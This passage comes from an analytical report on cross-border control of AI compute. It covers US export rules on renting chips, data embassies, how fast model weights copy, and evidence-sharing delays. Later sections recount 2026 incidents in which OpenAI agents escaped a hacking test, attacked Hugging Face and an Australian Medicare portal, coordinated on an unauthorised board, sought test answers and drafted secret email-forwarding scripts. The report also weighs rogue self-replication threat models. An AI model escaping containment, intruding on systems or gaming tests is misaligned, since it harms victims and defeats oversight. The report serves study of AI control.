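Moving the model to Brazil takes it out of German territory, though Germany could still regulate the service that Alder sells to Germans. The United States would keep its power over Amazon and Nvidia. To escape that too, Alder would need a provider and a chip maker from other countries, and there are few of either. According to the census, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres run by domestic providers. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which summarises the same research, adds that only the United States and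 China had domestic suppliers of accelerators, and that American companies supplied more than 95 per cent of the accelerators. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so Taiwan also has some power over the supply.

American providers are also important outside the nine clouds in the census. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) looked at 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated about half of them, weighted by investment. Investment is only a rough measure of computing power because it includes land and buildings.

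Some providers now sell "sovereign" services, which keep customers' data and computing within the customers' own countries. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* found that these services can give customers more control, but often change how they depend on foreign companies rather than ending that dependence. A German customer, for example, may get German staff and premises but American software and chips.

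### Orders to American providers

The best-known American power over foreign data centres comes from the CLOUD Act, the 2018 law that ended Microsoft's dispute with the FBI. It covers any data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", so a US court can order Amazon to produce a customer's files stored in Frankfurt without asking Germany. The provider can object, mainly when the customer is a foreigner living abroad and the order would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States.

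In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate hearing under oath that he could not guarantee that European law alone protected data stored in Europe. European customers had long assumed that it did, and *Sovereign Compute*, a newsletter article, treats his answer as the end of that assumption. However, he also said that Microsoft had never received a demand from US authorities for French data.

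The CLOUD Act lets the US government obtain data, which would probably include a model's weights if a customer stored them in a cloud account, but it does not let a court switch the model off. To do that, the government would use sanctions or export controls, which can forbid a company to serve a particular customer or country. Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox* reports that in 2026 an export-control order made the AI company Anthropic switch off its two most capable models for users worldwide. This account needs confirmation, because Axon invests in technology and promotes sovereign AI, and it gives no details of the order.

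Providers also cut customers off without a direct order. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned Nayara. Neither India nor the United States had done so. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara sued in Delhi. That September Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that Israeli intelligence was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's European data centres.

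AI developers can also restrict who uses their models. OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and refused service to any company more than half owned by Chinese firms, even if it was registered and operating elsewhere. A Chinese firm's majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore is therefore no longer eligible, because the rule looks through the subsidiary to its owners, much as section 7874 looked through Pfizer's planned Irish parent.

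Someone who rents a closed model can choose only among the processing locations its developer offers. *Beyond Training* notes that Anthropic, for example, lets customers choose between processing in the United States and processing anywhere.

### Chinese developers' rented chips

Chinese AI companies have moved more computing abroad to avoid a national rule than anyone else on record. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers could no longer freely buy the chips, but they could rent them in other countries.

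The *National Law Review*'s *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, as a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, far beyond what the size of their economies would suggest. JPMorgan, cited in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, found that customers with Singapore addresses accounted for 8 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls and 22 per cent some years later. These shares are poor evidence of how many chips were in Singapore, because many international companies are billed there but have the chips delivered elsewhere.

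*The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there, and the engineers used the data on the drives to train a model they planned to take home. The company first signed the rental contract through a subsidiary in Singapore and later set up a Malaysian company with three local directors and an offshore shell company as its parent.

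The same newspaper reported in November 2025 on a larger deal in Indonesia, where the telecommunications company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for around $100 million, for use by INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai. The seller, Aivres, was an American company partly owned by a Chinese firm that the United States had blacklisted. Lawyers considered the deal legal as long as INF Tech did not use the chips for military or intelligence work.

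The route extended beyond Southeast Asia. According to the *Financial Times*, Tencent got access to thousands of Blackwell chips in Japan through a local company, Datasection, under a contract worth more than $1 billion. The US government has also accused Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres. NDTV Profit adds that Moonshot reportedly also looked for access in Europe.

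Renting is hard to distinguish from smuggling when the buyer is a little-known company. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that had split off from a Chinese games company, bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products, according to a *New York Times* report in October 2025. American officials were investigating whether some of the chips had ended up in China. Nvidia said it had found no sign of that.

### US rules that follow the chips

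American export law can apply to a chip that has never been in the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends the law to some goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. The Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's chips use all three. A Malaysian company that wants to resell such a chip to China therefore needs permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, even if no American takes part in the sale.

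In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to chips sent to other countries for an entity headquartered in China, so a Chinese company could no longer buy them through a foreign subsidiary without a licence. Renting access to the chips still seemed to be legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

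The diffusion rule, the tiered chip rule of January 2025, would have limited how many accelerators most countries could import and required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May and did not replace it for 18 months.

BIS finally acted on renting in November 2026. Its new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It measures this by "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of about 15,800. The threshold is 12 million:

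$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760\ \text{chips}$$

At this rate, INF Tech's 2,300 newer chips would exceed the threshold several times over. Splitting them between buildings would not avoid the threshold if a network joined the sites, because the rule adds up "linked data centers" (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). The rule exempts computing that only ranks or recommends content, such as choosing videos for a social media user.

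The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Johor starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, which needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres with such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot send inspectors to Johor without Malaysia's consent, but it can stop the data centre from buying the next generation of chips. US authorities have similar leverage over foreign banks that hold correspondent accounts in New York. The threat is weaker against an operator that doesn't plan to buy more chips.

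BIS separately requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, but it exempts companies with American parents that meet the reporting rules. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the United States may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

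The main US measures had reached these stages by the beginning of December 2026:

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Controls of 2022 and 2023 | Require licences for advanced chips going to China or to Chinese companies abroad | In force |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Would have limited chip exports to most countries | Never enforced, formally withdrawn in November 2026 |
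| Remote Access Security Act | Would let the Commerce Department restrict remote access to chips | Passed the House in January 2026 but not the Senate |
| Cloud Security Act | Would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Remote access rule | Requires licences for data centres that rent many chips to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026, open for comment until 19 January 2027 |

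The two bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first. The new rule would then have to rest on existing law. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports all of it, because BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed more power. BIS also claims that its 2023 wording already covered data centres that rented more than half their computing power to a Chinese company, which surprised many of those companies. A court may eventually reject some of this, but Pfizer gave up its merger long before a court struck down the rule that had stopped it.

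Nvidia had already started to change its terms. CNBC reported that the company had told buyers it would not sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026)).

### Customer checks by compute providers

All these rules depend on identifying the customer. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the proposal a year later, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. The Cloud Security Act would require less of providers. Its sponsors want to stop China from "renting what they can't buy", but *US Cloud Bill Targets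 China AI Loophole* (2026) describes reporting under the bill as voluntary.

The November rule requires checks indirectly, through chip suppliers. A company that supplies chips to a foreign data centre must find out how the data centre checks its customers and whether Chinese companies own or control any of them. If the data centre will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. The supplier must also consider whom the data centre's customers are working for, since a permitted company might be training a model for a Chinese one.

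This puts the work on companies that may know little about their customers. A data centre in Malaysia could have rented servers to the engineers' employer and seen only a Malaysian company with Malaysian directors. It would have had to trace ownership through the offshore parent to find the Chinese owner, as a bank must do under the FATF standards. Unlike a bank, though, a data centre can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long. A customer who uses 2,000 chips continuously for two months is probably training a model and is hard to overlook.

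In the Chinese cases, the computing moved abroad, along with the training data and sometimes a few engineers. The developers, most of their staff and much of their business stayed in China, where the government could still regulate them. Malaysia and Indonesia could inspect the data centres, and the United States had leverage over Nvidia and the companies that wanted to keep buying from it. A response took just over four years, from October 2022 to November 2026, and it is too early to call it effective. Just before the rule came out, Chinese companies were hurrying to secure more Nvidia capacity overseas, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026).

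### Training and running a model

The BIS threshold restricts training much more than it restricts running a finished model. Training the most advanced models takes many chips that constantly exchange results. xAI's Colossus, the largest system in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, had 200,000 chips in March 2025, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts of power. The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, according to the paper.

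A finished model needs only enough chips to hold its weights in memory and answer its users. Moonshot's Kimi K2, which the company published in July 2025, has about 1 trillion weights. At one byte each they take up 1,000 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory:

$$\frac{1{,}000}{141} \approx 7.1\ \text{chips}$$

Eight chips can therefore hold the model, and 16 leave spare memory for running it. Two servers holding those 16 chips use roughly 20 kilowatts, less than a ten-thousandth of the power Colossus needed. A data centre just below the BIS threshold could run about 47 such instances for Chinese companies, each serving many users at once. The instances could also be spread across several unconnected data centres, since they don't need to exchange results as chips in a training run do.

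Large numbers of instances are another matter. Karnofsky's scenario had 300 million copies, each needing $10^{14}$ operations per second. An H100 can do roughly $10^{15}$:

$$\frac{3 \times 10^{8} \times 10^{14}}{10^{15}} = 3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{chips}$$

That is 30 million H100s, or 150 times as many chips as Colossus had. More efficient models would lower the figure, but a population of that size still could not hide in a few rented servers the way a group of 50 instances could.

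Kimi K2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. The developer of a closed model can refuse to serve a country or a customer, as Anthropic did with Chinese-owned companies. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them, and anyone with a copy needs only chips and electricity to run the model. Open weights therefore remove the developer's control but not the three layers of control over hardware.

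Published weights also make a late response less useful. If a company trains a model in Malaysia and publishes its weights, closing the data centre afterwards does not undo the training. The United States has stopped trying to control model weights, since BIS removed its licence requirement for them along with the rest of the diffusion rule, and that requirement never covered published weights.

### Data embassies

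A data embassy is a data centre in one country that holds another country's data under that country's legal protection. Estonia opened the first in Luxembourg after the two governments signed an agreement in 2017. It keeps copies of important state records there in case an attack destroys the originals, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. Monaco later made a similar arrangement. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would allow foreign governments, and in some cases companies, to keep data in the kingdom under foreign law.

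This would let an AI operator shop for a jurisdiction without moving its servers. It could use Saudi land and power under the law of whichever country had signed the agreement. But both governments would have to agree, and either could later change its mind. The host also controls the power supply and the network cables, even if its police can't enter the building. A data embassy for AI would need accelerators, whereas Estonia's records fit on ordinary servers. An agreement like the one between Estonia and Luxembourg does not bind BIS, so those accelerators would still be subject to US export controls.

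### Gulf data centres

The Gulf states have cheap energy, money and land, so power is a smaller problem there than in most places. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among the first users. Chips are the limit. In November 2025 the US government allowed the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips, and gave Humain of Saudi Arabia the same allowance. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips use

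$$35{,}000 \times 2\ \text{kW} = 70\ \text{MW}$$

which is less than 2 per cent of the planned campus. G42 would need many more approvals to fill it. The November 2026 rule keeps the licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for deals in which only approved companies take part.

The UAE could shelter Zhao from US prosecutors, but an AI company could not count on the same protection for its data centre, because the US could respond by cutting off the UAE's supply of chips. That could change if the UAE stockpiled enough chips or bought them from China.

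### Countries outside the American supply chain

Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot legally buy advanced American chips, so they have little to lose by sheltering an AI system that the United States wants to stop. They have few chips to offer, but smugglers can supply some, and a few dozen are enough to run a model like Kimi K2. A cluster large enough to train a leading model would be much harder to smuggle in, and its power supply would be visible in satellite images.

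Maintenance also favours small installations. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults occurred at the same rate per chip, a 16-chip installation would have one about every

$$\frac{54 \times 16{,}384}{419 \times 16} \approx 132\ \text{days}$$

The owner of an AI system could keep a few spare chips, and repairs do not always require Nvidia's help. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen repaired Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from China, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month.

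China is the only country outside the American supply chain that makes accelerators in large numbers. It also has providers and ample electricity, so AI systems could be both trained and run there. Its supply of chips was still limited in June 2025, when the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. An operator who moved to China would be out of reach of American export controls, but the Chinese government would control all three layers and could shut the system down without anyone else's agreement.

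## The speed of AI and the speed of law

A government that controls the chips can shut down an AI system only if it knows which computers the system is running on. Governments rarely had this problem with the multinational firms. Apple's Irish structure lasted 24 years and Swiss banking secrecy lasted 84, but Apple's companies were on the Irish register throughout and UBS never left Switzerland, so even a slow government could find them. An AI system's weights, however, could be moved to other computers before officials had time to respond.

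### Copying the weights

A trillion-weight model like Kimi K2 is a file of about one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data centre, can copy it in about 13 minutes:

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{10}\ \text{bits per second}} = 800\ \text{seconds}$$

On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, the transfer takes about 22 hours. Both figures assume the transfer runs at the connection's full speed, which long-distance transfers rarely do. Every computer that receives the file can also send it on, so the number of copies could double every 13 minutes and pass 1,000 in a little over two hours.

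Those copies would be 1,000 idle files on disks. Running one copy of a model this size takes about 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips, so running 1,024 copies would take 16,384, the number of chips Meta used to train Llama 3. Home computers are a poor substitute. Nvidia's RTX 5090, its best gaming card in 2025, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 32 of them just to hold the weights. Cards in different houses would run the model very slowly, because they would have to exchange data over home internet connections for every word it produced. Smaller models fit on a single card, but they are less capable.

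Each running copy also needs about 20 kilowatts, roughly what 16 American homes use on average. Renting the 16 chips costs $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month, at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. The compute provider wants an account holder and a working means of payment, and it can close the account. So although copying the weights takes minutes, finding somewhere to run them can take as long as it does for any other customer.

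### Evidence held abroad

Suppose an AI copy attacks a hospital in Lyon from a server in Ohio that somebody rented under a false name. The French police want the provider's records. The traditional route is mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to collect evidence under a treaty. A French magistrate writes a request, which the justice ministry sends to the US Department of Justice. Officials there check it against American law, and a US prosecutor asks a judge for an order. The provider then hands over the records, which travel back the same way. In *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that requests to the United States averaged about ten months.

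The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, removes most of these steps. Providers that offer services in the EU must name a representative there. A court or prosecutor in one member state can order that representative to produce data, wherever it is stored, within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency such as a threat to someone's life. A provider that disobeys can be fined up to 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

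Attackers usually connect through several computers in a row, and the records from one provider may only lead to the next. With four providers, the times add up:

| Route | One provider | Four in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance, average | 10 months | 40 months |
| e-Evidence, normal deadline | 10 days | 40 days |
| e-Evidence, emergency deadline | 8 hours | 32 hours |

The eight-hour emergency deadline is about 900 times shorter than the old average, but it is still long enough to copy the trillion-weight file 36 times. The regulation covers only criminal proceedings and only providers that do business in the EU. It lets a court obtain data but not switch off a server. If a provider objects that an order would break another country's law, a court has to decide. It is too early to know how often providers meet the deadlines.

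Speed matters less if the records survive. The same regulation lets authorities order a provider to keep data for 60 days while they prepare a full request. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, requires its members to staff a contact point around the clock for urgent help of this kind. These tools help authorities find out later who rented the server in Ohio, but they can't stop a copy that has already left it.

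### The Emotet takedown

Police can act across many borders in a day if they have prepared. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries took control of Emotet, a botnet, which is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Its operators sold access to other criminals, who used it to spread ransomware. According to Europol, the EU's police agency, Emotet relied on several hundred servers around the world. Police took over the network from the inside and redirected the infected computers to their own servers. The US Department of Justice counted 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and the takedown.

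The German federal police opened their investigation into Emotet in August 2018, 29 months before the takedown. They spent most of that time working out how the network fitted together, because operators who keep a few servers can rebuild the rest. Emotet still reappeared in November 2021, ten months after the takedown, because police had not caught everyone behind it.

A takedown of AI copies would need a similar list of machines. That list might be easier to draw up, because a trillion-weight model needs a rack of expensive chips, while Emotet could run on any office PC. But Emotet's operators took ten months to come back, while anyone with a copy of the weights and available chips could restart an AI system the same day.

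### The July attack on Hugging Face

Until the summer of 2026, estimates of how quickly anyone would notice an AI system out of control were mostly guesswork. In July, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR, a research group that tests AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

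The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. They reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to its timeline as relayed by the blogger Dubach. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that software built on a language model flagged the intrusion and AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, but did not yet know whose AI system was responsible.

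OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Its own monitoring raised an alert two days later, and on 20 July it found that credentials its staff had recovered matched those stolen from Hugging Face. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier chances. An alert on 27 June led staff to the same series of tests, but they saw no need to stop it. After a second alert on 5 July, they took a compromised service offline, and the tests resumed two days later. Detection was slow partly because staff misjudged what they had found, so faster alarms alone would not have solved the problem.

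The dates of the break-in are reliable because Hugging Face announced it before anyone knew OpenAI was involved. The account of what happened inside OpenAI depends much more on the company's own records. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI tools they call unreliable. They also let OpenAI remove confidential details, though they did not think this affected their conclusions.

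### Who could stop the agents

The models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, even while the agents were executing commands on Hugging Face's. Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems, but only OpenAI could shut them down. Much of the activity had ended before OpenAI knew about the attack, because many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July for reasons METR could not find out.

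After OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, it began containing the agents within hours. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything that used the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. OpenAI owned the computers and could search them without anyone's permission, yet it took nine days to find that last version. A police force looking for copies in data centres across several countries would have a much harder job.

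By 19 July, the agents had also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research systems, which set off the alert. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described this as OpenAI losing control of "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure. OpenAI regained control by cutting connections and rebuilding the machines. The incident is a reason not to assume that the owner of hardware can always see what is happening on it, but ownership was enough to end the attack.

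National borders played almost no part. Both companies are American, and neither needed a foreign government's help. The only foreign element was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that Hugging Face used to analyse the attack data after commercial AI models refused because the data looked like hacking. Its weights are published, so Hugging Face could run it on its own servers. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. He is probably right, and for several days nobody outside OpenAI could have ruled out that a Chinese company's model was responsible.

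The states' lawsuits came too late to affect the attack on Hugging Face, though they may change how companies run their tests. California filed a civil complaint on 17 November, four months after the attack, and about a dozen states are now suing OpenAI over its safety measures, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as believing that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", which made a prosecution less likely.

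### The Australian Medicare portal

An earlier break-in did cross a border. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some files that were not public. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records.

The government published almost 100 pages of correspondence about the incident in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, where staff noticed the message about 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.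 In Australian dates, the whole delay was

$$54\ \text{days unnoticed} + 29\ \text{days before OpenAI's email} + 9\ \text{days inside the government} = 92\ \text{days}$$

OpenAI may have found the break-in before recording it, so the 54 days are a maximum and the 29 days are a minimum. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the portal's own operators never noticed the break-in, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted to know why.

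| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in until the victim noticed | 2 days at most | Not noticed until OpenAI's email |
| Break-in until OpenAI noticed | 8 days | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI noticing until it told the victim | 1 day | At least 29 days |

Hugging Face responded faster partly because the attack was large, involving hundreds of agents over several days. A single agent that reads some files and leaves is much easier to overlook, so the Medicare incident may be the better guide to how long a few AI copies could go unnoticed.

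As far as the published account shows, no agent was still in the portal to be stopped when Australia learned of the breach. The border mattered because Australia depended on a foreign company to report the breach. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying victims was up to them, and said they would welcome a law requiring it. The Australian Federal Police never opened a criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Without a criminal case, even the fastest procedure for getting evidence from abroad cannot begin.

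On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Under these, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, AI companies would have to report such incidents quickly to a new regulator, which could impose large penalties. The government will also consider making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. It plans to introduce a bill in 2027, so the law will take effect at least six months after the break-in, and probably later. The government also hopes that AI companies will train models in Australia, because it thinks this would give the authorities more "access and influence". This is sensible, since it had to learn of the intrusion from an email.

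Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, said that the time between someone finding a software flaw and an attacker exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours (Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). He didn't say how this was measured, and the time varies greatly between flaws. If the figure is even roughly right, OpenAI's warning about the portal sat unread for more than three times as long as an attacker would have needed to exploit a flaw.

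### Incidents since September

OpenAI searched its records and found many more cases. By the beginning of October it had informed over 100 organisations of unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). This suggests that the two well-known incidents were not isolated, though it doesn't mean that agents broke into 100 organisations.

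Some later cases were milder. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them. NewCore, which sells security for AI agents, counted 31 failed attempts in five days by two xAI agents to get into apps on its staff's accounts.

There have also been false alarms. When Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase had outages in November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence was to blame. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators and the companies found ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug. As incidents become more common, it will take time to tell real AI incidents from coincidences.

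### Whether a population of copies could sustain itself

As far as is known, the agents in all these incidents worked for a developer or a customer who paid for the computers. Karnofsky's scenario requires copies that keep running after their operator tries to stop them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the skills this would take, such as obtaining computing power and keeping a copy running. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success rates on these tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. The tests used simplified settings, and the models did better at the early steps than the later ones. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

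That caution was reasonable for the models of 2025. The July attack shows that newer models can break into a well-defended company's systems under real conditions. But the agents were trying to pass a test. METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, and OpenAI thought they were looking for the answers. Neither explanation involves agents trying to survive outside OpenAI, so the attack provides little evidence about whether they could.

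The economic case for a self-sustaining AI population is stronger than it may seem. In Karnofsky's example, ten copies can share one H100 chip, so at $3 an hour per chip, each copy has to earn only 30 cents an hour. A copy that could do a remote worker's job would earn that easily. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) argued that AI systems outside anyone's control could fund themselves through cybercrime, and found no decisive barrier to their multiplying. Emotet offers some support for this, since it operated for about seven years before the takedown. Hundreds of the agents in July also organised themselves within days, although OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate.

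Honest work would probably pay worse than the 30 cents suggests. Companies would sell the labour of lawful copies of the same or better models, and competition would push the price down towards the cost of running them. An unauthorised copy would have to pay that cost plus the cost of hiding. That would leave the copy with crime, which would give victims, banks and the police a reason to look for it. Emotet's operators could also open bank accounts and meet associates in person, but an AI system would need a human's help to do those things.

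Size is the greater obstacle. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would need about 30 million H100s:

$$3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{chips} \times \$3 \times 8{,}760\ \text{hours} \approx \$790\ \text{billion a year}$$

That is roughly the annual sales of Walmart or Amazon. Customers on that scale cannot stay anonymous, and very few companies could supply the chips.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more worried. In a September essay he warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. That period runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast. Such a botnet could do enormous damage through ordinary computers, but those computers could not run a trillion-weight model at a useful speed. The agents directing the botnet would still need accelerators, and the operators of those accelerators could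 cut the agents off once they discovered what was happening.

A small population is more plausible. A few dozen copies of a capable model could keep running for months on rented or stolen chips, especially if a person helped them. The Medicare agent went unnoticed for up to 54 days inside a company that recorded everything the agent did.
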